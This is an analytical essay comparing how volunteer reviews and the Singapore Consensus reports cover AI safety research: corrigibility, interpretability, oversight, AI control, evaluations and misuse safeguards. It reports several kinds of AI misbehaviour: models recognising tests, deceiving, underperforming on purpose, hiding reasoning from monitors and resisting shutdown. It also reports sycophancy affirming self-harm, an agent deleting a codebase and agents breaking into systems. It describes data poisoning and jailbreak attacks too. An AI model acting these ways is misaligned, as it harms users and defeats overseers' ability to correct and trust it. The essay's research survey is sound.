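Three well-known AI safety groups, MIRI, Apollo Research and Redwood Research (which developed AI control), appear only on the 2025 list. The research group METR had two people on that list but is missing from the 2026 one, although one of them, Sami Jawhar, returned under a different employer. Of the seven non-profits on the 2025 list known for studying AI models or the theory behind them, only FAR and Palisade Research were also on the 2026 list. The 2026 list added others, including the Center for AI Safety and Bengio's LawZero.

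The absence of these groups from the lists doesn't show that the organisers had turned against them, because the lists record only who took part, not who was invited or who declined. The 2026 Singapore Consensus also still draws on the absent groups' work. It cites Redwood's original paper on AI control and discusses a test in which Apollo could not judge a Claude model's alignment because the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

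The number of people from Chinese organisations rose from 15 in 2025 to 22 in 2026, if Concordia AI counts as Chinese. Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and the start-up RealAI all appear in 2026, whereas no Chinese company did in 2025. Two people from a research academy under China's industry ministry also joined. The number from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI fell from 11 to 6, with none from xAI in 2026.

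Agreement on stronger safeguards for open-weight models may mean more because an Alibaba employee contributed to the text. Alibaba releases such models, so at least one contributor was a potential critic. But that is only one employee, and Casper and Mindermann state that contributors gave their own views, not necessarily those of their employers.

Between 2025 and 2026, the share of people from American organisations fell from about 35 per cent to just over 25 per cent, although some groups work in several countries and are hard to place. Singapore's share rose from 19 per cent to about 27 per cent. Its government employed 11 of the 20 people from public bodies in 2026, up from 8 of 21 in 2025. Three of the 11 are listed only as secretariat members, but IMDA officials were also among the writing coordinators in both years.

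Only 36 of the 113 people on the first list are on the second. All eight planners returned, but only 28 of the other 105 people did. The second edition therefore has much the same leadership as the first but mostly different commenters. This makes the agreement between the two editions somewhat more impressive than if the same 113 people had agreed again, although the newcomers started from a finished text.

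### What the word "consensus" means

A consensus usually means a view that nearly everyone in a group holds, but neither committee describes a vote, a required level of support or a way for contributors to approve the final text. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, says that it "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus". Consensus was therefore a goal of the conference as well as a description of its result.

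Readers cannot tell from a name on the list whether the person agreed with the whole text, agreed with most of it and saw nothing worth disputing, or lost an argument during the discussion. The Decoder's headline, *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*, reads as if everyone who attended had signed an appeal.

The text supports a weaker reading. Song and colleagues tried to include the terms and research topics suggested by people from universities, companies and civil society. It is easier to agree on a list when adding one person's topic doesn't mean removing another's. The committee also avoided arguments about terminology by defining its terms for this document only, without claiming that its definitions were better than others.

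Ranking the topics would have been much harder. Suppose three experts agree that topics A, B and C deserve funding, but the first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so any overall ranking would go against the majority on at least one pair.

Something similar seems to have happened in Singapore, at least in part. Bengio and colleagues on the steering committee report a high level of agreement on priorities, but admit that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the research. They do not say how many disagreed or about what. A government without enough money for everything on the list would need to know this, because it has to choose what to fund.

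There is a good case for working this way. The committee published its first edition within two weeks of the meeting, which would have been difficult if participants had voted formally on every passage. Employees of rival companies and officials of rival governments could comment without asking their employers to approve each sentence. Giving each of them a veto might have left only statements too vague for anyone to object to.

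People can also agree on research while disagreeing about how serious the danger is. In 2025, Song and colleagues reported that experts were divided on whether humans might lose control of AI within several years, with some calling it implausible and others likely. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent can both want better ways to measure the risk, because good evidence could change either person's mind.

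An argument against the procedure is that it gives a small group a lot of influence outsiders cannot see. The committee and the writers chose the starting text, and anyone who wanted a different structure had to argue against a finished draft. Some people may have stayed silent because they agreed, and others because they were busy or thought an objection would be pointless. The International AI Safety Report at least had a procedure for recording dissent, which one government nominee used, while the Singapore documents print no individual objections.

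The 2026 conclusion states that "we" believe it is in no nation's interest to treat progress in AI as a race between global powers. This is a political judgement in a document otherwise limited to technical research, and it is unclear whether "we" includes the contributors from OpenAI and Huawei. The statement is remarkable if it does, but if "we" means only the writers, it tells readers little about what the two companies' employees think.

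The Singapore Consensus also acknowledges that it was drafted in English, that its contributors came from only some parts of the world, and that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. Including more countries at the next meeting would widen the range of contributors but would not show how strongly the participants agreed.

The organisers could measure support for each research topic using the Delphi method, which Song and colleagues recommend in the 2025 edition's advice on assessing risks. In this method, experts typically give their judgements anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Contributors could score each topic this way, and the organisers could publish the range of scores beside it. Funders would then know which topics almost everyone put first and which were on the list mainly because nobody had objected.

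## How theory, interpretability and oversight appear in each document

An agenda's name can disappear while researchers continue the same work. One small example is a paper on AI systems that learn by imitating people, which Larks praised as excellent in 2021. A blog post explained that the paper was about mesa-optimisers, trained models that pursue goals of their own, but the paper itself never used the term. Larks wondered whether this was because of academic reviewers. A search for the term would have missed the paper.

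The agendas on theory, interpretability and oversight have all changed names or places between documents. Counting headings and words shows how visible each label is, but checking whether the work has also lost prominence requires looking for the same questions and papers under other headings.

### Counts of headings and words

| Document and unit | Agent foundations and corrigibility | Guaranteed safety | Interpretability | Scalable oversight | AI control |
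|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larks 2018, headings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shallow review 2023, topics in its outline | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| International AI Safety Report 2025 and 2026, numbered sections | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Singapore 2025, labelled passages | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Singapore 2025, words | 155 | 335 | 470 | 125 | 25 |
| Singapore 2026, labelled passages | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Singapore 2026, words | 0 | 125 | 220 | 165 | 0 |

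The outline of the 2023 shallow review names 14 topics in four classes. Two of the topics, "agency" and "corrigibility", fall under agent foundations and corrigibility. A third, "ontology", could also belong there, since it concerns how an agent divides the world into concepts. Guaranteed safety falls under a single topic that also covers several other ambitious plans.

For the Singapore documents, a labelled passage is a section or a paragraph with its own label, and a section counts once however many paragraphs it has. Words in the running text were counted by hand and rounded to the nearest five, excluding citations, labels and the short summary boxes added in 2026. The main parts grew from 24 pages to 34, so a passage that stayed the same length took up a smaller share of the second edition.

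Larks has zeros because he sorted research by organisation. The 2018 edition had at least seven works on scalable oversight, about 8 per cent of the total, but no heading for them.

The zeros for the International AI Safety Report also come from its structure, which groups research by purpose. Tegmark and colleagues refer readers to its chapters, but they cite research papers in their passages on corrigibility, interpretability, scalable oversight and guaranteed safety. They use the report mainly as evidence of how serious the risks are. Because the report assesses evidence, it is a more natural source for that than for a list of research that has yet to produce results.

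### Agent foundations and corrigibility

Larks placed MIRI, the main group working on agent foundations, first in his first three editions. In 2021 he also named corrigibility as one of FHI's research subjects. Donors who read his reviews would have repeatedly come across this research as the work of organisations that might need money.

In 2023 Gavin made theory one of his four classes. It had five topics, more than any other class, but that reflected the variety of ideas, not the number of people working on them. He estimated that one entry had about one full-time person, and put two question marks after the estimate.

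By 2025, corrigibility seemed to interest only a minority, even among the volunteers. The website for Arb Research's survey, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, matches research agendas to 13 "orthodox problems", which are core difficulties according to one view of the field.

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence could fool human supervisors | 26 |
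| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence could hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| Capable agents tend to seek the same means, such as survival and resources | 8 |
| A confined system might escape | 8 |
| An agent with a goal has reasons to resist correction | 6 |

Corrigibility ranks seventh of the 13 problems by number of agendas, with about one in twelve of the survey's roughly 70. Specifying human values has four times as many. The six problems ranked below corrigibility have four agendas or fewer each, and one has none.

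These counts are based on the reviewers' guesses and don't reflect the size of each agenda. The problems also differ in breadth. Almost any attempt to train a model to do what people want relates to specifying values, while few researchers try to design an agent that accepts being shut down. The eight agendas on survival and resources may also help with corrigibility, since an agent that seeks to survive has a reason to resist being shut down.

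The 2025 Singapore document has one paragraph on corrigibility and agent foundations, in a section called "AGI and ASI control problem". (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, means AI far beyond human level at all cognitive work.) It is the second of five items in the section and is longer than the paragraph on scalable oversight. Tegmark and colleagues also list "stronger theoretical foundations of advanced agents" among the research priorities in the document's part on development.

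In the 2026 edition, section 3.2 has a new title, "Controlling and evaluating highly capable AI systems", and keeps only two of the five items: scalable oversight and the use of non-agentic AI (systems that do not act on their own) as guardrails. The edition also omits the paragraph on corrigibility and agent foundations and the sentence that made theoretical foundations a priority.

Much of what the paragraph covered is still in the 2026 edition, though in other places. It had described four subjects:

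- **Shutdown and correction.** The 2026 section on loss of control suggests measuring whether models resist shutdown, and the companion report on agents makes interruptibility one of its ten principles.
- **Self-improvement.** The 2025 paragraph asked whether a system that rewrites itself would keep its goals. The 2026 writers ask mainly how far AI has automated AI research and how fast that could go.
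- **Game theory between agents.** This is now part of a new section on trustworthy interaction between multiple agents.
- **Behaviour in simulations.** Agents may act differently if they infer that they are in a simulation. In 2026 a similar concern appears as evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

The documents classify a 2025 paper on multi-agent risks by Lewis Hammond and others in different ways. Tegmark and colleagues cite it under both agent foundations and tests of systems with several agents, while in 2026 the writers cite it only in passages on multiple agents. Hammond's earlier work appeared in other categories. Larks tagged a 2021 paper of his as game theory, and in 2023 Gavin listed him under theory, on an agenda that uses causal models to find out when an agent has an incentive to misbehave.

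The treatment of shutdown changed in substance as well as in name. In 2025 Tegmark and colleagues divided it into two problems. The first was the mechanical problem of building an off-switch that works when a system runs on many machines, or when something else has to take over driving a car. The second was the system's motives, because it is hard to ensure in theory that an agent has no incentive to interfere with its off-switch. Corrigibility research deals with this second problem. The companion report lists interruptibility among its principles for operating an agent, which suggests that interruptibility mainly concerns the first.

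Tests for shutdown resistance do deal with motives, but they are narrower in scope than a theory of corrigibility. If a model never resists in 1,000 attempts to shut it down, that is useful evidence about that model in those conditions. It does not explain why the model complied, so it offers little assurance about a more capable successor. A satisfactory theory would have to explain why, and nobody has yet found one.

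Agent foundations lost prominence between the two Singapore editions. The questions that researchers can test on current models moved to new headings, but two others did not: how to design an agent with no reason to resist correction, and whether a self-improving system would keep its goals.

Research on specifying human values fared better. Both Singapore editions, which are meant for officials, include it under the engineering term "specification". Both recommend "assistance games", in which an AI system has incomplete information about what its user wants and has to infer the rest while helping. The idea comes from a 2016 paper by four Berkeley researchers, including Stuart Russell, who was on both Singapore committees. Larks had known this research as the work of CHAI, and Gavin listed it as reward learning.

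### Theory under an engineering label

The section "Guaranteed safety by design" in the 2025 Singapore document belongs to the same class of work as the theory that volunteers had reviewed. In 2023, Gavin listed two plans of this kind under theory.

In the first plan, by David Dalrymple and others, an AI system builds a detailed simulation of the world that people can understand. People say which futures they would accept, and a formal check establishes whether the AI's plans stay within those limits. In the second, by Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark, an AI must prove that each action it recommends is safe. A separate program checks each proof and allows only the actions whose proofs pass.

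Two years later Tegmark helped write the Singapore Consensus, which describes three approaches to guaranteed safety: turning what a model has learned into verified code, building models of the world that support proofs, and assembling systems from smaller, already verified parts. For the whole section, it cites a 2024 paper led by Dalrymple and co-written by Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, three of the eight members of the planning committee.

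They also explain a limit of the first approach. A physicist who has discovered how to steer a rocket can usually write the method as a program, but she cannot write down how she recognises her mother's face. A model may likewise have skills that nobody can turn into code, so the verified version would be able to do less than the original.

The 2025 document acknowledges that formal proofs also depend on their assumptions. If engineers prove that a car will always stop in time, but their model of the road leaves out ice, the car can still crash on an icy road even though the proof is valid.

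Guaranteed safety is related to agent foundations but does not replace it. Researchers in agent foundations want to know what a rational agent is and how it would reason about itself. Researchers in guaranteed safety can leave those questions open, provided that a checker can tell a safe action from an unsafe one. The Singapore document has about 490 words on theory, more than on interpretability, if everything in Gavin's theory class is counted. Theory would appear to have almost disappeared by 2025 if only MIRI's subjects were counted.

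Coverage of guaranteed safety by design shrank from about 335 words in 2025 to 125 in 2026. The topic lost its own section, and its three approaches were reduced to one sentence in a section on verification. The claims also became more modest. The aim changed from proving that code and containment measures "meet precise specifications" to proving that they have certain properties related to safety. A summary box in the 2026 document adds that current methods are not practical for the most advanced systems.

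The introduction to the 2026 part on development still promises methods for building systems "guaranteed to meet their specifications" and gives two of the three approaches as examples. This line apparently remains from the first edition, although the section it described has been removed. Counting the mention would overstate how prominent guaranteed safety is.

### Interpretability as understanding and as proof

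Larks gave interpretability little space in 2018, but he did discuss it in his last edition. Researchers had worked out what some individual neurons in image networks responded to, and he wondered whether this would be as easy in a language model. One of them replied that their team had published its first paper on the question the day before. They could not yet interpret individual neurons, but in some cases they could explain what an attention head was doing. (An attention head is a component that moves information from one part of a text to another.)

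By 2023 interpretability was a large subject. Gavin described it as figuring out what a trained model is "actually computing", and put it in the class "Understand existing models". In its most ambitious form, researchers would automatically find every circuit in a model, meaning every group of parts that together carry out some step of its reasoning. They would then use this map to predict whether the model would do something bad and, if so, delete or edit it. As a fallback in case complete understanding proved impossible, researchers in another entry hoped to read a model's goals at a higher level without tracing every step.

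In the 2025 shallow review, Arb Research treated interpretability almost as its own category, using the word as another name for white-box safety. Tegmark and colleagues instead put it under verification, the part of development where engineers check whether a finished system meets its specification.

The two placements imply different standards of success. In the example of the bank whose chatbot must never reveal one customer's balance to another, suppose one team of researchers works out exactly how the chatbot calculates interest. This is a success if the aim is to understand models, and other researchers may build on it, but it gives the bank no evidence about whether the chatbot keeps balances private. Suppose another team trains a probe that uses the chatbot's internal activity to detect 95 of every 100 leaks, though nobody knows quite what the probe is responding to. The probe is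 a poor explanation of the chatbot, but it gives the bank evidence about whether the chatbot is following the rule.

The Singapore Consensus (2025) also compares interpretability with simpler methods. It calls for techniques that "beat black-box baselines", which means finding more faults than people can find by studying a model's behaviour from outside. For example, if a simple filter that reads a chatbot's answers detects 97 leaks in 100, a probe of the model's internals fails this test unless it catches some that the filter misses. Volunteers who list a research agenda in a community review do not have to consider whether another method would work better.

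Some of the volunteers' categories were moving towards the same standard. The *Pragmatic interpretability* entry in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025) covers researchers who want an immediate, measurable effect on specific safety problems, and estimates that 30 to 60 people work on this full-time. By 2025 the volunteers' class included work aimed at results as well as work aimed at understanding, so wanting results did not set the institutions apart from the volunteers.

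*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Samuel Marks and others, appears in both documents. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, compiled by volunteers, classifies the paper by its tools and lists it among the outputs for pragmatic interpretability. In the Singapore report, Tegmark and colleagues classify it by what someone could use it to check. They cite it in a paragraph on studying the goals of AI systems and again in a section on "model organisms", which are models with a deliberately planted flaw that researchers use to test whether a safety method can find it.

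The 2026 edition renamed the "Interpretability" section "Understanding system behavior and cognition" and shortened it from about 470 words to 220. Most of that reduction came from moving two paragraphs elsewhere. The one on whether a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning went to the part on control, and the one on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data went to a section on that data. Including them, the total is about 415 words, about 12 per cent less than before.

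Even that figure depends on what counts as interpretability. About 100 of the 415 words describe a new subject, the use of methods from psychology to study how models behave without looking inside them. Without those words the total is about 315, a third less than in 2025. The writers also dropped paragraphs on linking a model's behaviour to features of its input and on studying its goals.

Their opinion of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a model's internal algorithms, had become less favourable too. In 2025 they wrote that its techniques "uniquely" allowed people to assess what goes on inside a model. In 2026 they dropped that word and said it was unclear how useful the newer techniques were compared with simpler ones, although some developers had begun using interpretability to test alignment and monitor running models. This use shows that the techniques are practical,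 but not that simpler ones would have missed the same problems.

The 2026 note for officials splits up the old section's contents further. Its coverage of loss of control includes keeping a model's written reasoning honest and readable. The note does not mention mechanistic interpretability or refer to the sections on understanding models and formal guarantees, so an official who read only this note would not learn that either field exists.

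### Scalable oversight and AI control

Scalable oversight has had a steadier position. Larks discussed it under several organisations, and the 2023 shallow review then made it the main topic of the class "Make AI solve it". Gavin thought that the big companies were "betting the farm" on it. This is evidence of its prominence in the field, but he did not mean it as praise. He warned that the approach would work only if AI capabilities did not jump suddenly and models did not irreversibly learn the wrong lessons.

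The name of his category suggests that AI systems will do much of the work of making AI safe. The Singapore Consensus classifies oversight research as control, a way to supervise a system that already exists. Neither category fits perfectly. People can also use oversight during training, and the Singapore Consensus mentions it again when discussing how to specify what a system should do.

Oversight is the first item in the section on highly capable systems in both Singapore editions, and the only one of the five agendas in the table that is longer in the second, growing from about 125 words to 165. Most of the increase comes from a sentence about a research gap: nobody has verified that the AI systems acting as overseers are themselves aligned. This gap had practical consequences because companies had begun to use AI to check the safety of other AI. The note for officials makes closing it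 a priority.

Oversight research received more space but not more approval. In 2025 the writers called one line of it "promising", but a year later they removed the word and added a warning about "safetywashing", the use of safety to justify work that does not make anyone safer overall. A company that can supervise more capable systems can also build them, perhaps including systems that people cannot monitor themselves.

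Gavin's doubt was that scalable oversight might fail just when people needed it, whereas the Singapore warning is that it might work and still make the world no safer, because companies would use it to move faster. Better experiments could settle much of Gavin's doubt, but whether oversight makes the world safer depends on what companies do with the results.

AI control is harder to follow because the word "control" has many uses. In Gavin's category "Control the thing", the entries closest to AI control came from Redwood Research. He described one as "soft boxing" and remarked that many people were already doing something similar without naming it. By 2024, the shallow review's editorial described a general turn from alignment towards control.

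The 2025 Singapore document barely reflects this turn. It covers AI control in about 25 words, in a bullet point under non-agentic AI systems as guardrails. This placement is odd because the untrusted model in AI control may well be an agent. An official could read the whole "Control" section without realising that AI control is also the name of a separate agenda.

The 2026 edition drops the bullet point on AI control and no longer uses the name, but it still cites Redwood's original paper twice, once on monitoring systems that try to evade oversight and once on using weaker, trusted systems to watch stronger, untrusted ones. The 2025 edition had already included the second idea in its paragraph on scalable oversight. AI control's main idea therefore stayed in the text, which is nearly the reverse of what happened to corrigibility, where a related practical topic stayed but the central question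 disappeared.

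## How testing, misuse safeguards and societal resilience appear in each document

The main parts of the Singapore Consensus grew by ten pages between 2025 and 2026, even though the passages on theory and interpretability shrank. The 2026 version gives more space to tests of dangerous capabilities and to open-weight models, and it adds a separate part on societal resilience.

The table below uses the same measures as the earlier one. Word counts again leave out citations, labels and the summary boxes that the writers added in 2026.

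| Agenda | Shallow review 2025 | Singapore 2025 | Singapore 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and risk assessment | 12 entries, 183 papers | 7 sections, 6 pages | 5 sections, 10 pages |
| Misuse safeguards | 1 entry, 5 papers | 2 passages, 205 words | 2 passages, 295 words |
| Open-weight models | 1 entry | 1 passage, 180 words | 1 passage, 450 words |
| Provenance of content and models | Not mentioned in its scope | 2 passages, 220 words | 2 passages, 240 words |
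| Hardware mechanisms and compute tracking | Not mentioned in its scope | 3 passages, 180 words | 2 passages, 205 words |
| Incident response and resilience | Excluded | 3 passages, 310 words | 1 passage, 335 words |

For Singapore, the misuse safeguards row covers the passages on resisting malicious prompts and monitoring users. The 2025 figure for incident response includes a passage on logging what AI systems do. Larks is missing because he had no heading for any of the six agendas.

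Coverage of open-weight models more than doubled in length, while the last three agendas each grew by less than 15 per cent. Resilience therefore gained much more prominence in the headings than in the word count.

### Evaluations and risk assessment

In 2018 no language model could guide anyone through a laboratory procedure, so Larks had little to read about dangerous capabilities. By 2021 he was discussing at least one evaluation, a test of truthfulness. In 2023 Gavin nearly left out evaluations because he considered them safety work but not alignment.

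By 2025, evaluations had their own category in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety. That category, *Evals*, lists 183 papers, about 22 per cent of the sum of the paper counts beside the survey's headings. The figure is approximate because a paper may appear under several entries.

The largest entry, with 57 papers, is red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to see what it will do. Five other entries, with 45 papers in total, concern what a model might hide. Researchers test whether it recognises when it is being tested, conceals messages in its output, deceives people, pursues a secret long-term goal or underperforms on purpose. The entry on biological and chemical weapons has 6 papers.

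The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) gives more weight to harm that people do with AI. Its part on risk assessment opens with cyberattacks, biological weapons, sexual images and psychological harm. It discusses a model's ability to recognise a test mainly as a reason to distrust the results.

That part has fewer sections than in 2025 because several were merged. Benchmarks and dangerous capabilities now share a section, and metrology, the science of measurement, no longer has its own. Song and colleagues had used that section to describe three ways a test can mislead. Suppose a model scores 90 per cent in a chemistry exam. It may have seen the answers during training, in which case the score measures memory. It may know the chemistry but be no help in a real laboratory. Or the exam may cover school chemistry when the tester wanted to know about nerve agents.

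The 2026 writers add that evaluations tend to underestimate how badly a model can behave, because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests did not detect that GPT-4o had become far too eager to agree with people, and the model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Testers can get closer to the worst case by removing a model's trained refusals, giving it tools or slightly altering its parameters, but no established method can identify the worst case with high confidence.

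Outside testers also need access to the model. Both Singapore editions describe an ideal "double-blind" arrangement, in which the tester never sees the parameters, so cannot steal the model, and the developer never learns which tests the tester ran, so cannot prepare for them. The 2026 edition says that such infrastructure is possible, but that developers have implemented less of it than they could.

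A test result is of little use to a regulator until someone has decided what should follow from it. Bengio's second key update to the International AI Safety Report counts 12 companies that had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025. These frameworks usually set thresholds of dangerous capability at which the company will add protections or delay a release. Many do not explicitly connect the thresholds to real-world harm, so it is hard to tell whether a company has set them too high. The Singapore Consensus calls for research on better thresholds. Arb Research excludes standards from its survey, so its reviewers could list every test without considering what score should stop a release.

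### Safeguards against misuse

Although Arb set misuse aside, its survey has an entry for the filters and monitors that surround a finished model. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025) estimates that more than 100 people work on them full-time. Researchers hope that enough hardened layers can prevent harm even if the underlying model has weaknesses.

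Bengio covers the same research for policymakers and cites at least two of that entry's five papers. In one, researchers tested classifiers against thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks. The other describes using a few examples of a new jailbreak to defend against similar ones. The key update explains where this work fits among other defences, whereas the survey's entry lists who did it.

The key update describes safeguards that begin during training, when a developer can filter the data or teach the model to refuse harmful requests. In a finished product, monitors can check the hardware, the user's prompt, and the model's internal activity, written reasoning and answer. After release, watermarks and similar tools help investigators trace the model's output.

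Combining layers can help a great deal. If a model refuses 80 per cent of harmful requests, a filter stops 80 per cent of the rest, and a check on the answers stops 80 per cent of what remains, fewer than one request in 100 gets through. This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but Bengio reports that attackers can defeat several layers by designing an attack to break each one.

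Attackers can also tamper with the training data. As few as 250 malicious documents can make a model misbehave when it later receives a particular prompt, and some research suggests that the attack takes few resources whatever the model's size. Developers can also weaken their own defences by training a model on feedback about its written reasoning, because it may learn to leave out the suspicious steps and still misbehave.

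The Singapore writers became more critical of adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and then train it to resist. In 2025 Song and colleagues called training on such attacks "particularly common and effective". A year later Bengio and colleagues called it "a standard but flawed defense". They cite a competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 deployed AI systems, but they also report that developers have made their safeguards much harder to break. Both can be true, because the number of successful attacks does not show how many attempts failed.

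In the 2025 edition, Song and colleagues discuss harmful distillation, a form of misuse in which someone copies a closed model by training another model to imitate it. The part of the 2026 edition on development has no passage on this.

### Open-weight models

For open-weight models, which users can run without monitors or filters, all three documents favour keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Arb Research calls the aim "deep ignorance". An attacker would have to teach the model the subject, which is slower and more expensive than undoing its refusal training.

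The alternative is unlearning, which removes knowledge after training. Bengio reports that attackers can reverse it by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples. In 2025 Song and colleagues wrote that a few dozen steps of retraining, each a small adjustment to the model's parameters, were often enough to undo the best protections against tampering. By 2026 the best unlearning methods could withstand several hundred steps. That suggests some progress, but running several hundred steps still takes little effort for someone who already has the model.

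Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data. The model was more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as models protected after training.

However, according to Bengio, filtering may work better against complex tasks, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. It can also remove skills that customers want. A developer can probably sell a chatbot that knows little about pathogens, but programming is one of a model's most valuable skills, and it also helps people break into computers.

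The three groups overlap, so their agreement on filtering is less impressive than it looks. Stephen Casper helped write both the key update and the Singapore Consensus, and Arb names him among the researchers under unlearning.

The documents differ more in how directly they criticise developers. Arb Research writes that Chinese companies, most of which release their models' weights, often don't try to be safe, even in the ordinary sense of adding safeguards. The 2026 Singapore document, whose contributors included an Alibaba employee, warns that "other developers" are about to release very capable open-weight models, but doesn't name them. Arb could be blunt because it didn't need anyone's agreement. Its account is more useful for learning which companies lack safeguards, though its judgement is brief and sweeping.

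The Singapore Consensus says more about the choice governments face between open and closed model weights. It argues that releasing some models' weights might enable serious misuse, while keeping others closed might hold back science or concentrate power. It also calls for more work on resilience, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

### Provenance and hardware

Bengio's key update devotes nearly two of its eight pages on technical methods to provenance, or where content came from, and the related problem of identifying AI agents. One way to record the provenance of AI-generated content is a watermark, a pattern that people do not notice but a detector can find. To add one, a chatbot might use certain words slightly more often than a person would, and an image generator might make tiny changes to an image's pixels.

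He also reports that people can remove or forge these marks with fairly simple editing. The Singapore writers compare them to fingerprints, which help the police even though criminals can avoid leaving them. In 2025 Song and colleagues thought progress would require more reliable methods and wider use. In 2026 the writers named standardisation and integration into applications as the largest barrier.

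Some techniques help trace where a model came from. A developer can train a model to give its name and version when asked, or hide a watermark in its parameters. Researchers can also compare two models to infer whether one is a retrained version of the other. These techniques help investigators identify which open-weight model caused a harm, but Bengio warns that very broad tracking could become surveillance of legitimate research.

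The discussion of hardware mechanisms changed more in substance than in length. In 2025, Song and colleagues described tools that would let the owners of computing hardware know what their customers were running, and suggested that chips could block or halt a job that failed an authentication check. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues described nearly the opposite arrangement, in which the customer's work would stay hidden from the hardware's owner unless the customer chose to prove something about it. The 2026 document omitted the passage on blocking jobs.

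The change makes the proposal easier for rivals to accept, since neither has to reveal its model or give anyone a switch that could turn off its computers. It also makes the proposal weaker, because the chips would let a government prove that it was keeping a promise but would not stop it from breaking one.

Arb does not mention watermarks or hardware checks when it sets out the scope of its 2025 survey. Both are close to subjects it deliberately leaves out, including standards, secure data centres and what it calls "technical policy".

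### Incident response and resilience

The new Singapore part on resilience has nine labelled topics. Seven already had passages in 2025: computing hardware, user monitoring, usage patterns, content provenance, model provenance, incident response and agent identification. An eighth, how institutions should adapt to AI agents, had only one sentence in 2025.

The ninth is new and concerns AI that companies use internally before releasing it. By 2026 developers were using such systems to build new models and check their safety, without outside oversight. Bengio and colleagues want basic measures of this work, such as how research effort is divided between people and AI, and whether automated safety research is keeping up with automated capabilities research. They also want secure ways for outside authorities to learn about internal systems powerful enough to fall under regulation.

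The advice on incidents also became more specific. The 2025 paragraph on resilience called in general terms for stronger economic, biological and information security. The 2026 document lists steps that companies and governments could take: preparing for attacks in each field, building AI for defenders, reporting incidents, teaching the public to recognise scams and helping institutions recover. It adds that preparing for terrorism with AI may be especially important "in the coming months". That is easier for an official to act on than a general call for resilience, but the document does not estimate how likely such an attack is.

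Arb Research says it does not cover resilience "at all" but gives no specific reason. It defines safety in terms of unintended effects, which helps explain why it excludes misuse. That definition doesn't explain why it excludes resilience, because a hospital needs a plan for an AI system that fails by accident as much as for one that a criminal has attacked. Length is a more likely reason, since Arb complains that the survey is too long to read even without these subjects.

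Larks had a clearer reason for giving policy work little space, because for most of the series he doubted that campaigning for regulation would help. Neither omission shows that the writer thought preparing for accidents was worthless.

### Seven areas for officials

In their note for officials, Bengio and colleagues regroup the research under seven policy areas. The developments in this table come from the executive summary, the note and the main text.

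| Policy area | Development | Research wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | New models raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000 per cent | Harder tests of hacking ability and faster repairs |
| Biological and chemical security | Several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse | Uplift studies and screening of DNA orders |
| Child safety and image-based abuse | AI video tools that lack safeguards became widely available | Shared data filters and safeguards that survive retraining |
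| Mental health and consumer protection | Chatbots supported vulnerable users' harmful beliefs and plans | Gradual releases with trials of their effects |
| AI agents in the economy | An agent deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025 | Confinement and live monitoring |
| Open-weight models | They trail the best closed models by an estimated 3 to 12 months | Tests of what a model can do after malicious retraining |
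| Loss of control | Developers use AI to supervise other AI | Ways to check that the supervising systems are trustworthy |

Some research directions apply to all seven, among them agreed risk thresholds, secure access for outside testers and shared incident reporting.

The section on child safety reports that photorealistic AI videos that appear to show child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000 per cent between 2024 and 2025. It does not give the starting number, which is usually small when the percentage increase is this large. The section's other figure is a better guide to the scale of the problem: 1.2 million children in 11 countries said that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year.

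The writers consider the science here comparatively mature. The field mainly lacks common standards, wider use of existing tools, and safeguards that people cannot easily remove. Only the last is chiefly a research problem, so a government that only funded research would leave much of the work undone.

For mental health, the proposal is modelled on drug trials. A company would first test a system on a limited group, look for harm and then release it more widely. It could also look for early signs outside its own tests. Researchers who studied an online forum about ChatGPT found a sharp rise in posts about attachment and emotional dependence nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the problem.

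User monitoring was proposed in 2025 as a way for companies to find malicious users. It is now also proposed as a way to find vulnerable ones, which is difficult to do without many false alarms. Suppose 100 of a service's 100,000 users are in danger, and a detector finds 90 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag about 1,090 people, of whom about 1,000 are not in danger. A company could offer all of them a helpline number with little harm, but alerting their families or the police would be a mistake in eleven cases out of twelve.

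The section on agents is limited instead by its date. Participants met in May 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The main text is dated July but does not mention those incidents. Its call for research on confining agents is based on earlier cases in which an agent damaged the systems of the company using it, such as the deleted codebase.

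## Did authorship cause the differences?

The volunteer reviews and the institutional documents emphasise different research, but they also differ in date, readership and sources. If authorship explains a difference in emphasis, that difference should remain when these other factors are roughly equal and shrink when the authors are the same. Nobody can test this experimentally, but some pairs of documents come close to providing the comparisons needed.

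### Three documents from one year

Comparing documents from the same year removes most of the effect of changes in the field. In 2025, the first Singapore Consensus came out in May, the second key update to the International AI Safety Report in November, and Arb Research's shallow review in December.

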